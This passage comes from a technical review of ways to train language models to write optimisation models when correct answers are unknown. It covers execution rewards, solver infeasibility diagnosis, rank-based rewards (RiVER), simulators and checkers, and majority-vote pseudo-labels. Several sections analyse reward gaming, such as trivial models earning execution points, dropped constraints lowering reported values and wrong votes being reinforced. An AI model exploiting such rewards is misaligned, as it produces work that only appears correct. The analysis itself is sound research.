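Nobody seems to have tried CARE on optimisation modelling, where it would be harder to use. In the mathematics experiments, the correct answers already existed and the method only had to reveal them. With a 20% budget, experts would have to formulate about 600 of OMSO's 3,000 problems, more than OptiMind's team checked in a month. The choice of problems also depends on the model's latest attempts, so the experts couldn't do all the work in advance. With 64 problems in each round of training, they would have to supply about 13 formulations before the next round could begin.

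## What running the model can reveal

Known answers are scarce, but running an attempt takes little computing time. The run produces error messages, a solver status, a plan and an LP file of the model the code built. An execution signal is anything we can learn from these outputs without a known answer.

### From code that runs to the right kind of model

The basic execution signals come in a fixed order, because an attempt has to pass each one before it can show the next.

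| Signal | Faults it exposes | Faults that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| The code parses | Missing brackets, broken indentation | Anything in the optimisation model |
| The code runs | Misspelt solver commands, undefined names, expressions the solver can't accept | Any wrong model that the solver accepts |
| The model is feasible and bounded | Contradictory constraints, an objective with nothing to limit it | Missing constraints, wrong numbers |
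| The LP file has the expected direction and types of variable | Continuous carts, missing yes-or-no decisions | The right kinds of parts with the wrong content |

A golf-cart program that maximises the number of carts fails the third signal because its objective is unbounded. One with continuous variables passes the third but fails the fourth. The program that limits golf carts to 60% of the pull carts passes all four. It minimises, has two integer variables, and returns 38 with the status "optimal".

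Crashes can expose real modelling errors. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a factory can make a product on any of four devices, each with a fixed set-up cost. One attempted model multiplied each set-up cost by the condition x > 0, where x is the amount made on that device. The idea is right, but Gurobi can't compare a variable with a number inside an objective, so the program crashed. A working model needs a binary variable for each device.

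The LP file can also reveal faults that don't change the objective value. In another of their examples, a company may use vans or electric vehicles but not both, and one attempt left this rule out. The goal is to minimise pollution, and at least ten trips must be by truck, each producing 100 units of pollution. Ten truck trips carry 1,000 of the 1,800 units of goods, and 14 trips by electric vehicles, which don't pollute, carry the rest. The minimum pollution is therefore 1,000 units with or without the rule. The LP file would show that the attempt has no binary variable, but a reader would see this as a fault only if they expected one because of the either-or choice. Comparing the LP files of several attempts is one way to form that expectation.

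Infeasibility is harder to interpret because it may be the correct answer, as it is when the golf course owns only 25 carts. *ORPilot* (2026) describes a system that treats an infeasible result as a mistake and asks the language model to revise its work. If the real problem has no solution, the system uses up its retries and then reports a failure. Yang and colleagues' system stops when the solver reports "infeasible", which avoids wasted retries but leaves the model uncorrected when its constraints contradict each other by mistake. A training reward for feasibility would favour attempts that make an impossible problem solvable by dropping a constraint.

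### Which constraints conflict

Solvers can also show which constraints conflict. CPLEX and Gurobi can both find an irreducible infeasible subsystem, which is a set of constraints that cannot all hold together, though the rest can hold if any one is removed.

Suppose the golf course owns 35 carts and its fleet must include at least five pull carts. The correct answer is still 29. The attempt with the misread ratio needs 38 carts, so the solver reports that its model is infeasible. *Diagnosing Infeasible Optimization Problems Using Large Language Models* (2023) describes a simple way to find the conflict, called the deletion filter, which tries leaving out each constraint in turn:

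1. Without the minimum of five pull carts, the model is still infeasible, so this constraint stays out.
2. Without the requirement to move 80 guests, the model is feasible, so the requirement goes back in.
3. Without the ratio, 19 golf carts and five pull carts carry 81 guests, so the ratio goes back in.
4. Without the limit of 35, the model can use 38 carts, so the limit goes back in.

The guest, ratio and limit constraints remain. One of them is faulty, but nothing shows which. Deleting any one of the three would make the model feasible, but deleting the ratio would give a plan that breaks the 60% rule.

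A solver can also repair the model by relaxing constraints, with a penalty for each violation. In this example, it could add three carts or leave six guests behind, depending on the penalties. *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (2025) points out that most such methods look for the smallest change and often overlook what the user wants. If the course owned 40 carts, the misread ratio would cause no conflict for the solver to detect.

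The conflict can also appear far from its cause. *OptiRepair* (2026) inserts ten types of error into supply chain models. Four of these types produce misleading subsystems, and finding the fault means tracing its effects through several stages of the supply chain. Some errors leave the model feasible but make its plan irrational, so *OptiRepair* also applies five checks based on supply chain theory.

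*ORLoopBench* (2026) tests whether language models can learn this kind of repair. It contains 5,362 broken linear and mixed-integer models. After each change, the solver runs again and recomputes the conflict. Reinforcement learning with these solver checks raised an 8-billion-parameter language model to 95.3% on the benchmark's main measure of repair for linear programs, against 92.4% for leading general-purpose models. The skill carried over to mixed-integer models.

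This is good evidence that solver feedback can teach a small model to debug, but every task in the benchmark starts with a fault that already shows up as a conflict. Also, when language models rewrote a whole program instead of editing it, the new version could be feasible but solve the wrong problem.

### Paying for programs that run

SIRL, the system of Chen and colleagues, includes execution in its training reward. An attempt can earn:

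- 0.5 points for format, if the reasoning, formulation and code each appear inside the required tags.
- 1 point for execution, if the code runs.
- 2 points for accuracy, if the objective value is within 0.01 of the known answer.
- A bonus of 1 point, in the second stage of training only, if the answer is right and the LP file shows an advanced technique.

The techniques that earn the bonus are binary variables, nonlinear terms and "big-M" constraints, in which a binary variable and a large constant M switch a restriction on or off. In the vehicle problem, a correct model with a binary variable would earn 4.5 points in the second stage, while the model without the either-or rule would earn 3.5. The bonus can therefore give the better model a higher score when both return the right value. But it doesn't depend on whether the problem needs the technique, so a golf-cart attempt could earn it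 by adding a binary variable that does nothing useful.

SIRL still needs known answers, which it gets by vote, both for the accuracy points and for the bonus.

SIRL also changes the penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. The penalty for a token is proportional to

ρ − log ρ − 1,

where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its reference probability. This is zero when the two are equal and grows as they move apart. SIRL applies it only to the formulation and the code, which have to stay well formed, and leaves the model free to try new ways of reasoning. Chen and colleagues compared this partial penalty with a full one and with none. The table gives the percentage of problems solved and, in brackets, the percentage of programs that ran and returned a valid result.

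| Penalty | ComplexLP | IndustryOR | OptMATH-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulation and code only | 62.1 (97.2) | 33.0 (96.0) | 29.0 (88.1) |
| Whole attempt | 58.3 (97.6) | 30.0 (95.0) | 26.9 (89.1) |
| None | 57.8 (94.8) | 29.0 (87.0) | 27.5 (72.5) |

The partial penalty is best on all three sets, though only by three to nine problems. On OptMATH, whether a program runs is only loosely related to whether its answer is right. Without a penalty, about 30 more programs out of 193 failed to run, but only three fewer problems were solved. Most of those additional programs would probably have given wrong answers even if they had run.

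The two-stage reward made a similar difference. With the first-stage reward alone, accuracy fell from 62.1% to 55.0% on ComplexLP and from 33% to 27% on IndustryOR, but rose slightly on the easy NL4OPT problems. With the second-stage reward alone, which gives the bonus from the start, accuracy was the best on OptMATH-Bench, at 31.1%, but fell from 96.3% to 92.2% on NL4OPT. Over five test sets, the two-stage version averaged 62.1%, the first-stage reward 58.7% and the second-stage reward 59.6%.

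Chen and colleagues didn't test SIRL without its execution point, so these results don't show how much that point helps. In the nearest evidence, Zhao and colleagues kept only the final-answer signal, and the share of programs that ran fell by 2.6 percentage points, to 85.3%. But they also removed the scores for format and headings, so the separate effect of rewarding execution is still unknown.

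### What a trivial model earns

Here is a complete model that ignores the golf-cart problem: minimise x + y, where x and y are non-negative whole numbers, with no other constraints. The code parses and runs, the model is feasible and bounded, and the LP file shows the right objective direction and variable types. The solver returns 0 carts and the status "optimal".

The published rewards treat this program differently. The table assumes a well-formed response in each case.

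| System | Program crashes | Trivial model | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIRL, first stage | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| MiniOpt | 0 | 0.5 | 4 |
| PEARL, after running code at least once | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| OMSO | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In SIRL, the trivial model's reward is a third of the way from the reward for a crash to the reward for a correct answer. The harm this does depends on which attempts the training compares. Suppose two of eight attempts produce the trivial model and the other six are serious attempts that crash. Under GRPO, SIRL's first-stage rewards would give each trivial attempt an advantage of 1.73 and each serious one −0.58. Under a right-or-wrong reward, two correct attempts and six wrong ones would get the same advantages.

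SIRL uses another algorithm, REINFORCE++, which compares rewards across a batch of different problems. If half the attempts in a batch earn 3.5 and half earn 1.5, the mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 1, so a trivial model, which earns 1.5, gets an advantage of −1. The execution point therefore encourages trivial models early on, when most attempts crash, but not once the average reward passes 1.5. This may be why SIRL learnt to solve problems instead of just writing programs that run.

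Incomplete models are a more realistic danger than empty ones. *ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on problems that combine several requirements. In the most extreme case, 91.1% of the programs gave a feasible solution, and so would have earned an execution reward, but only 0.5% were correct.

The solver never receives the problem text, so even better diagnostics couldn't show whether the model describes the problem the user asked about.

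### Reading the solver's messages

Execution results can also be given to the language model as feedback instead of being used to calculate its reward. In *PEARL*, the language model can run code, read the output and revise its work over up to eight turns, including one for its final answer. *PEARL* does not reward error messages or solver statuses, so the language model gains nothing by writing a trivial optimisation model that merely runs.

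In one published session, the language model passed the solver a function instead of an expression. It used the error message to correct the constraint, then solved the problem and checked that the quantities were whole numbers.

Access to tools explains only part of PEARL's results. Before PEARL's training, the 4-billion-parameter base model averaged 22.2% over eight test sets when it had to answer in a single turn, and 36.3% with the same tools and turn limit as PEARL. After training, it averaged 69.7%. The base model seldom ran code, while the trained model typically ran code once or twice per problem, rising to more than four times per problem on OptMATH-Bench.

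The developers also retrained SIRL on PEARL's data, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter base model as PEARL. Both models wrote code in Pyomo, a modelling library that works with several solvers. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved and includes the released version of SIRL, which was trained on different data and used Gurobi.

| | PEARL | SIRL, same data | Released SIRL |
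|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight test sets | 67.9 | 57.2 | 66.8 |
| All 1,677 problems | 77.8 | 73.0 | 82.3 |
| ComplexLP | 87.4 | 44.1 | 79.3 |
| OptMATH-Bench | 3.6 | 1.2 | 27.7 |

PEARL leads the retrained SIRL by more than ten points on the first average, and about half of that lead comes from ComplexLP. The comparison doesn't control for training compute. The released SIRL, which answers in a single pass, solved more problems overall than PEARL. Interaction seems to help when the data are the same, but a single-pass system with suitable data and a familiar solver can do as well. PEARL's 4-billion-parameter version generates nearly 9,900 tokens per problem, compared with about 1,500 for DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger general model.

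As one would expect, training mostly fixed code that didn't run. Among the base model's failures that PEARL later solved, 73.8% were crashes and 12.6% were wrong objective values. Crashes fell from 66.2% of all failures before training to 14.3% afterwards, when wrong objective values made up 53.4%. PEARL still fails on about a fifth of all problems, so roughly one problem in nine ends with a program that runs but returns the wrong value.

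A language model can also write its own checks, and PEARL prompts it to confirm that its solution meets every constraint. But such checks may repeat the program's errors in representing the problem. *VERAS* (2026) gives an example from operating theatre scheduling. The program did not account for equipment shared between rooms, and neither did the checks that the same system wrote. The schedule passed even though it assigned one piece of equipment to overlapping operations.

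### Changing the data and watching the answer

Testing a program on new data doesn't always require knowing the correct value for those data. A golf course can't need more carts for fewer guests. The model that requires seats to equal guests exactly gives 29 carts for 80 guests but 31 for 79, so it must be wrong.

Lian and colleagues use a simple form of this idea. They change a number to an extreme value, such as a thousandth of the original, and suspect a missing constraint if the objective changes by less than 5%. If a program reads in the 60% limit but no constraint uses it, changing the limit will leave the answer at 20 carts, whereas a correct model's answer would jump to 80. But some correct models' objectives don't change either. In the workshop that can sell at most 70 bookshelves, the best plan makes only desks, so cutting the bookshelf limit leaves the profit at $5,000.

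*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) develops tests that a correct model always passes, provided somebody has identified the role of each number correctly. For example, having more of a limited resource can't make the best plan worse. If there is nothing to deliver and there are no fixed costs, the cheapest plan should cost nothing. Making an activity prohibitively expensive should have the same effect as removing it. If two products have the same role in a problem, swapping all their data shouldn't change the best plan's value.

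They tried these tests on 326 correct models from NL4OPT and on 6,947 copies, each with one deliberate change. The tests work best with a reference structure, which states the constraints the model should contain. Without one, the structure has to come from the model under test. The table shows the percentage of models that each method, including Li and Hai's own version of the 5% rule, flagged as faulty.

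| Fault | With reference structure | Without | 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise and maximise confused | 100.0 | 100.0 | 56.4 |
| Inequality reversed | 73.3 | 49.6 | 63.6 |
| Constraint missing | 42.9 | 0.0 | 86.8 |
| Term missing from the objective | 44.2 | 19.9 | 89.8 |
| None (correct model) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 54.9 |

The 5% rule finds most missing constraints, but it also flags more than half of the correct models. On MAMO EasyLP, removing the flagged candidates before taking a majority vote lowered accuracy from 43.6% to 29.8%. Li and Hai's tests never flagged a correct model in this experiment, but without a reference structure they found no missing constraints. A constraint missing from the model is also missing from the structure taken from that model, so the two agree.

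Even so, behavioural tests can find errors that comparing the result with a known answer misses. Among the models with faults that the tests could in principle detect, 1,321 still returned the correct value. When the tests used a reference structure, they caught 40.4% of these models.

Optimisation models written by a language model are harder to judge, because another language model first has to identify the role of each number. Li and Hai examined 562 programs that a 7-billion-parameter model had written for NL4OPT problems and that returned the right value. The tests flagged 155 of them, of which 36 were defective, so at least 6.4% of the 562 programs were unfaithful to the problem. The other 119 were flagged because the second language model had misread the role of a number, for example by mistaking an amount per unit for a minimum requirement. A more cautious version of the tests flagged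 only 13 programs with the right value, but it also caught fewer of the wrong ones.

A program can also react plausibly to new data for the wrong reason. Zhang and colleagues found an example in an IndustryOR problem about a factory that makes toy boats, planes, trains and trucks. The written model required at least as many planes as boats, but the code reversed this constraint. The code still passed ReLoop's tests and returned 623, the known answer.

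Other checks look for suspicious plans or unused data. *OptiLoop* (2026) flags plans in which every quantity is zero when the problem calls for some activity, and code that never uses a cost given in the data. The first check would catch the trivial golf-cart model, but not one that required a single cart. Li and Hai's system rejects models that leave out a number from the text. This would catch both models, but the system exempts percentages, so it could still accept a golf-cart model without the 60% rule.

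These tests are fast enough to use in training. Li and Hai's take about 0.014 seconds per model, or under six minutes for the 24,000 attempts in one pass through OMSO's problems. But if they were used as a reward without reference structures, they would never penalise a missing constraint as such, and a system could learn to pass by writing simpler models. Li and Hai describe a system for planning vehicle routes, VRPCoder, that does use a behavioural check as a training reward. The check gives each program some route plans that obey all the rules and others that break exactly one, and tests whether the program accepts the valid plans and rejects the invalid ones. Someone has to know the rules to prepare those plans, but the same rules can be used for many routing problems.

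## Ranking attempts when the best answer is unknown

Suppose two golf-cart plans both move 80 guests and obey the 60% rule, but one needs 31 carts and the other needs 34. We can tell that the 31-cart plan is better without knowing that 29 is possible. Training could use such comparisons instead of known answers, provided they come from a trustworthy source. In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions Can Improve LLMs*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried this on programming contests with a method called RiVER.

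### Contests without a known optimum

The contest organiser AtCoder sets optimisation problems that are too hard to solve exactly in the time allowed. In one of them, 300 points drift across a square whose opposite edges join up, and a program has to bond them into ten groups of 30 within 1,000 time steps. Bonded points drift together, and the aim is to minimise the total distance between pairs of points at the moment they are bonded. A fixed evaluator checks that the groups have the right size, adds up these distances and converts the total into a score. This doesn't require knowing the lowest possible total.

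For each problem, the language model writes 16 programs, which all run on the same ten hidden instances (data sets the model hasn't seen). A program is invalid on an instance if it crashes, runs too long or breaks a rule. Otherwise it gets a score for that instance, and higher is better.

Scores distinguish between attempts more finely than a right-or-wrong reward does. Lin and colleagues show that the probability that all G attempts get the same feedback is Σ p_z^G, where p_z is the probability that an attempt gets feedback z. With eight attempts and a 2% success rate, a right-or-wrong reward gives all eight the same feedback 85% of the time. If there were four equally likely feedback values, this would happen about 0.006% of the time (4 × 0.25⁸).

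The programs being compared must be scored at the same time. Some AtCoder contests award points relative to the best solution known so far, and *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) points out that a stored score of this kind goes out of date as soon as a competitor improves. RiVER avoids this problem by comparing only programs from the same group.

### How raw scores mislead

The obvious reward is a program's average score over the instances. Here is how it can go wrong, with two invented programs:

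| | Instance 1 | Instance 2 | Instance 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 50 | 60 | 9,000 | 3,037 |
| Program B | 30 | 40 | 9,200 | 3,090 |

Program A is 67% better on the first instance and 50% better on the second. Program B is only 2% better on the third, but it has the higher average score because scores on that instance are large. Lin and colleagues call this scale dominance.

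The other problem, frequency dominance, arises because GRPO adjusts the model once for every attempt, so the small adjustments for a common solution add up. Suppose one of the 16 programs uses an excellent method and scores 100, ten use the same mediocre method and score 80, and five score 20. The mean is 62.5 and the standard deviation is 29.0, so the excellent program gets an advantage of 1.29 and each mediocre one gets 0.60, or 6.0 for all ten. The mediocre method therefore receives almost five times as much total reinforcement as the excellent one.

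### From ranks to rewards

RiVER replaces the scores with ranks:

1. Rank the programs separately on each instance. Multiplying all the scores on an instance by a thousand then changes nothing.
2. Give tied programs the average of the places they occupy. Two programs that tie for first place each get rank 1.5.
3. Turn each rank r into a reward s, using the formula below.
4. Average the rewards over the instances, and use the result directly as the program's advantage.

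In a group of G programs, the reward on one instance is

- s = −1 if the program is invalid;
- s = 1 if it is valid and r = 1;
- s = clip((G − 1 − r)/(G − 3), 0, 1) − 0.5 otherwise.

Here "clip" raises any value below 0 to 0 and lowers any value above 1 to 1. In a group of 16, second place gets 0.5 and the last two places get −0.5. A sole winner gets 0.5 more than second place, while most neighbouring places below that differ by only 1/13, or about 0.08.

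If programs A and B take the top two places on every instance, A now scores higher, with (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.83 against B's 0.67. In the other example, with a single instance, the excellent program scores 1. The ten mediocre programs share places 2 to 11, so each has rank 6.5 and scores 8.5/13 − 0.5 = 0.15, for a total of 1.5. The mediocre method still gets more reinforcement overall, but only one and a half times as much, down from nearly five times.

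Ranking also discards the margin between programs, so one that wins by one point gets the same reward as one that wins by a thousand. Since RiVER doesn't subtract the group's average reward, a group of 16 invalid programs all get −1. AERO similarly gives an equal penalty to every attempt when they all fail.

### Results on contests and on ordinary programming tests

Lin and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and GLM-Z1-9B, on just 12 AtCoder problems. They tested the models on ALE-Bench, a set of earlier AtCoder contests, and on three tests in which a program passes only if its output is exactly right: two versions of LiveCodeBench, and problems from USACO, an American programming olympiad. The table gives each model's percentile rank among human contestants on ALE-Bench (lower is better) and its average accuracy in per cent on the three exact-answer tests.

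| Reward in training | Qwen3-8B, contest rank | Qwen3-8B, exact answers | GLM-Z1-9B, contest rank | GLM-Z1-9B, exact answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 86.4 | 48.6 | 88.2 | 42.8 |
| Raw scores | 82.5 | 48.7 | 83.6 | 44.7 |
| Scores rescaled within each instance | 80.1 | 48.2 | 80.6 | 44.7 |
| Evenly spaced ranks | 78.9 | 48.5 | 80.2 | 43.9 |
| RiVER | 77.5 | 51.0 | 78.8 | 46.2 |

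RiVER improved the contest rank by 8.9 percentage points for Qwen and 9.4 for GLM, though both models still finished behind more than three-quarters of the human contestants. On the exact-answer tests they gained 2.4 and 3.5 points, without having trained on any problem with a known answer.

Lin and colleagues say that training on raw scores improves contest results, but that the gains don't carry over to the exact-answer tests. Their figures support this for Qwen, which gained only 0.2 points on those tests. But GLM gained 1.9 points from raw scores, more than half of what it gained from RiVER.

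Giving the winner extra weight seems to matter most for this carry-over. Compared with evenly spaced ranks, it improved the contest rank by 1.4 points for each model and exact-answer accuracy by about 2.4 points. Lin and colleagues suggest that separating the best program from the rest teaches more general skills. The differences are small, so the comparison would need repeating with other models.

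Before training, Qwen's program for the drifting points grouped them by their numbers in the list, regardless of where they were. After training with RiVER, its best program grouped points that lay close together, by repeatedly adding the point nearest to the group. Training on raw scores led to a similar program that measured distance only from the first point in each group, which gave looser groups and higher costs. Both programs made all their bonds at time zero, so neither waited for points to drift closer together. Ranking only compares attempts with each other, so it can't reveal this missed opportunity until some attempt waits.

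### Why a modelling system can't be ranked by its own values

In a contest, the organiser supplies the evaluator and every program has to satisfy the same rules, but a modelling system writes the rules itself. Dropping a constraint can only add to the plans the solver can choose from, so the reported minimum can fall but never rise. Ranking attempts by their reported values would therefore favour models with missing constraints.

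Bu, Tang and Zhang (2026) also point out in *OR for AI That Does OR* that each formulation measures its objective over its own set of feasible plans, so the values of two formulations aren't directly comparable. They propose comparing the plans instead, using a program separate from all the formulations. In the golf cart example, this program would take the number of golf carts, x, and the number of pull carts, y, confirm that both are non-negative whole numbers, that 4x + y is at least 80 and that x is at most 0.6(x + y), and then return x + y.

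| Attempt | Reported value | Plan (golf carts, pull carts) | Checker's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 0 | 0, 0 | Infeasible |
| 60% rule missing | 20 | 20, 0 | Infeasible |
| Continuous variables | 28.57 | 17.14, 11.43 | Infeasible |
| Correct | 29 | 17, 12 | Feasible, 29 carts |
| Ratio misread | 38 | 14, 24 | Feasible, 38 carts |

Ranking by reported value puts the attempt with no constraints first and the correct one fourth, whereas ranking by the checker's result puts the correct attempt first and the one with the misread ratio second. The checker doesn't use the fact that 29 is the minimum. It would also reject the attempt that reports 29 but swaps the two kinds of cart in its plan, which a comparison with the known answer would accept. But it would pass the attempt that treats only the pull carts as continuous, because with 80 guests that model also returns 17 and 12.

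RiVER's formula would need some changes for this use. It gives less credit to programs that tie for the top score, which makes sense in a contest, where they are probably copies of one idea, but in modelling all correct attempts reach the same value. If two of eight attempts are correct, one misreads the ratio and five are infeasible, the correct ones tie for first place and earn 0.5 each, only slightly more than the 0.3 earned by the one that misreads the ratio.

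The problem is more serious when no attempt is correct. If the attempt with the misread ratio is the only feasible one, it ranks first and receives a reward of 1. That is appropriate in a contest, where a poor solution that works is a step towards a better one, but in modelling it reinforces a misreading of the problem that a reward based on a known answer would have penalised.

### When the system writes its own checker

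A checker is often easier to write than an optimisation model. For a delivery problem, it can follow each vehicle along its route, track the load and arrival times, and report any limit the plan breaks. The optimisation model has to express the same rules as inequalities that hold for every possible route. *NEMO* (Song, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes a system based on this reasoning.

In NEMO, a coding agent writes both an optimisation model and a simulator, a program that works out what would happen under a given plan. The agent also writes tests that the simulator must pass before the system uses it. The simulator accepts a plan if it is feasible and if the objective value the simulator calculates matches the one from the optimisation model. Otherwise, the agent gets a list of the violations and revises the model.

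Adding the simulator raised accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2% on OptMATH-Bench and from 71.9% to 75.6% on BWOR, a set of 82 textbook problems. On IndustryOR, accuracy stayed at 60%. The full system reached 63% there, but its simulator sent only five of the 100 problems back for revision, and four of those ended up correct. It therefore missed nearly all of the 37 wrong results. Faulty test problems account for some of these, but accuracy was still only 75% after Song and colleagues removed them.

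The simulator probably missed so many errors because the agent writes both it and the optimisation model from the same problem text and the same summary of that text, so the two can share a mistake. NEMO's acceptance test is also weaker than a ranking. NEMO would accept the plan with 14 golf carts and 24 pull carts, because the plan is feasible and both programs would count 38 carts. A ranking would at least place it below any attempt that found a plan with 29 carts.

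In *CP-SynC*, Song and Cohen (2026) found that revising models to satisfy checkers written by language models could slightly reduce accuracy. The checkers were written from the problem text alone, so errors in the models being tested couldn't influence them. On 100 scheduling, planning and puzzle problems, these revisions changed accuracy from 78.0% to 77.7% with one language model and from 64.3% to 63.7% with another. Accuracy rose to 82.3% and 67.0% only when the system could also reject errors reported by a checker and had other agents weigh all the evidence before choosing a model.

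To measure those accuracies more reliably, Song and Cohen put each proposed plan into a reference model that people had vetted. They checked that the plan broke no constraint and used the solver to determine whether any plan had a strictly better objective value. This settles whether the proposed plan is optimal, but it requires a correct formulation of every problem.

### Checkers tested on known plans

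Bu and colleagues try a compromise, in which a language model writes the simulator but people supply the evidence that it works. Their system, OSCAR, needs about ten example plans for each problem, labelled as feasible or infeasible, with a reason for each infeasible one. The examples can come from earlier planning periods or similar sites, so nobody has to know the best plan for the new data. The language model revises the simulator until it labels every example correctly. OSCAR then freezes the simulator before work on the optimisation model begins.

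The simulator ranks every feasible plan above every infeasible one. It orders feasible plans by an objective value that it calculates itself, and infeasible plans by how many rules they break. The simulator must recalculate the objective because, as *VeriSimpl* (2026) notes, feasibility checks don't test whether a model optimises the right thing. OSCAR keeps the best attempt so far and continues looking for a better one even after finding a feasible plan.

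Bu and colleagues tested OSCAR on five hard problems from operations research journals, using two small language models whose single attempts were right 29% and 48% of the time on average. With OSCAR, the same models were right in 95% to 100% of runs. Ranking attempts without revising them could have achieved much of this improvement. On a vehicle-routing problem, only 7% of the weaker model's single attempts were right. Bu and colleagues estimate that the model could about match OSCAR's 95% by making independent attempts until 27 in a row brought no improvement, then keeping the best. This would cost nearly twice as much as using OSCAR, so revising attempts mainly saved money.

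These figures come from searching for an answer without any training, and the test was favourable. Bu and colleagues chose five problems whose descriptions, reference solutions and official checkers agreed, and all five problems needed some data preparation. They also judged each optimisation model on only one set of data, where a wrong constraint may make no difference.

The simulator can get a rule wrong if none of its examples test that rule. Suppose the golf course supplies two examples, a feasible plan with 17 golf carts and 12 pull carts, and an infeasible one with ten of each, which carries only 50 guests. A simulator without the 60% rule would label both correctly but wrongly accept a plan with 20 golf carts and no pull carts. Bu and colleagues therefore recommend pairs of examples that differ in one respect, so that one obeys a rule and the other breaks it. *Reproducing History Is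 Not Enough* (2026) similarly warns that matching past records is only one of several ways to validate a simulator written by a language model.

A missing rule does more damage in a ranking than in a pass-or-fail check. Without the 60% rule, a pass-or-fail check would accept both the 29-cart plan and the 20-cart plan. A ranking would put the 20-cart plan first, and a reward weighted towards the winner would teach the model to leave the rule out. The more the reward favours the top-ranked attempt, the more completely the checker has to cover the rules.

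People supply the rules for VRPCoder, the vehicle-routing system whose behavioural check serves as a training reward. For *Beyond Objective Equivalence*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) had an expert write a solver template for each of 18 kinds of routing problem. A program fills in the customers, vehicles and distances, so one template yields any number of training problems, along with plans that obey every rule or break exactly one. The trained 8-billion-parameter model solved 93% of the test problems, which included three kinds it hadn't trained on. The same checks also filtered the examples it had first learnt to imitate, so the reward alone doesn't explain this result.

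VRPCoder's reward still compares the objective value with the template's optimum, which a solver can take too long to calculate when there are deliveries to hundreds of customers. A template could still check and score any delivery plan without the optimum, and attempts could be ranked against each other by objective value, as in RiVER, but nobody seems to have trained a modelling system this way.

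## Agreement among attempts as a substitute for the answer

A vote can be taken using only the attempts, while ranking them requires someone to supply a checker. If six of eight golf-cart programs return 29 and the other two return different numbers, 29 is probably right, and training could reward the six without looking up the answer.

### From voting on answers to training on votes

Voting was first used to choose a language model's answers, without training the model. In a technique called self-consistency, the model solves a problem several times and returns the most common final answer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek-AI trained without example solutions, scored 86.7% on AIME 2024 this way.

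Test-time reinforcement learning, or TTRL, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, turns the vote into a training signal. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, describe how it works. The model makes a group of attempts at a problem that has no stored answer. The most common result, â, becomes the pseudo-label, and an attempt with result a_i gets the majority-vote reward

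r_i = 1 if a_i = â, and 0 otherwise.

GRPO then turns these rewards into advantages as usual. "Test-time" means the model can train on the questions it has to answer. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, TTRL raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average on four mathematics tests from 17.5% to 37.0%, and an 8-billion-parameter model's from 47.6% to 58.2%.

### When the vote is right

If 40% of a model's attempts at a problem are correct, whether the correct answer wins the vote depends on how the other 60% are distributed. The table gives the chance that the correct answer wins, with ties split evenly.

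| Wrong attempts | 10 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All return the same number | 27% | 5% |
| Spread evenly over six numbers | 76% | 99.9% |

More attempts help when the errors scatter and do harm when they coincide. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two sources of error behind this. A small sample may miss the answer that the model gives most often, or that answer may itself be wrong. For problems with two possible answers, they show that m attempts miss the model's usual answer with probability at most

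e^(−2m(p − 1/2)²),

where p is the share of correct attempts. This limit shrinks quickly as m grows, but a wrong usual answer stays wrong however many attempts the model makes. The attempts generally can't reveal it either, because a wrong answer with 90% support looks just like a right one.

Here are two groups of eight golf-cart attempts, each with three correct ones. In the first group, three attempts return 29, two leave out the 60% rule and return 20, one returns 38, one returns 28.57 and one crashes. The vote picks 29, and training works as it would with the known answer. In the second group, three attempts return 29 and five leave out the 60% rule and return 20. The vote now picks 20, and the advantages are:

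| | Known answer, 29 | Vote, 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Three correct attempts | 1.29 | −1.29 |
| Five attempts without the 60% rule | −0.77 | 0.77 |

Every advantage has the right size but the wrong sign, so training on this group moves the model in exactly the wrong direction. SIRL's richer vote wouldn't prevent this, because it doesn't compare constraints.

### Why modelling errors may coincide

When a language model does its own arithmetic, its mistakes can produce many different wrong numbers. In optimisation modelling the solver does the arithmetic correctly, so wrong answers can differ only if the formulations do. Every attempt that leaves out the 60% rule but is otherwise right returns exactly 20, however different the programs look.

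All the attempts also come from one model reading one text, so they are not independent checks on how the text should be read. The IndustryOR problem about storage can be read to mean that products A and B share a space, or that the limit applies only to A. If the model favours the first reading, it will probably adopt it in most attempts, and a vote will then return that reading's answer with high agreement.

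Nobody seems to have tested this argument by counting how often wrong attempts at modelling problems agree. Some errors, such as miscopied numbers, should differ from one attempt to the next. In the SIRL tests, voting helped on average, but a plain vote among ten responses still gave the wrong answer to more than half the problems.

### OR-R1

Ding, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *OR-R1*, applied the majority-vote reward to optimisation modelling. They first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate worked solutions from ORLM's data, using either 3,000 examples or only 100. They then trained it with GRPO on the problems of eight test sets, without the answers. The reward in this second stage has three parts:

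- Format: the share of six required headings and markers that appear in the response.
- Valid code: 1 if the program calls the COPT solver correctly.
- Vote: 1 if the program's objective value is the most common one in the group.

The table gives the average accuracy over the eight test sets, in per cent.

| | 100 worked solutions | 3,000 worked solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 59.5 | 64.6 |
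| Imitation, then the second stage | 65.9 | 67.7 |

The second stage added 6.4 points with 100 worked solutions and 3.1 points with 3,000. ORLM itself, which used about ten times as many examples as the larger set, averaged 63.5%. Imitating 100 worked solutions and then applying the second stage did slightly better than imitating 3,000 alone. Unlabelled problems may therefore replace many of the worked solutions.

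Ding and colleagues also report that the gap between pass@1 and pass@8 narrowed from 13% to 7%. Pass@1 rose by 3.1 to 6.4 points, which would account for at least half of the narrowing, so pass@8 probably stayed level or fell a little. Training seems to have made the model more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve, without enabling it to solve many new ones.

To see which parts of the reward matter, they repeated the second stage with different combinations of those parts, starting from the model trained to imitate 3,000 solutions.

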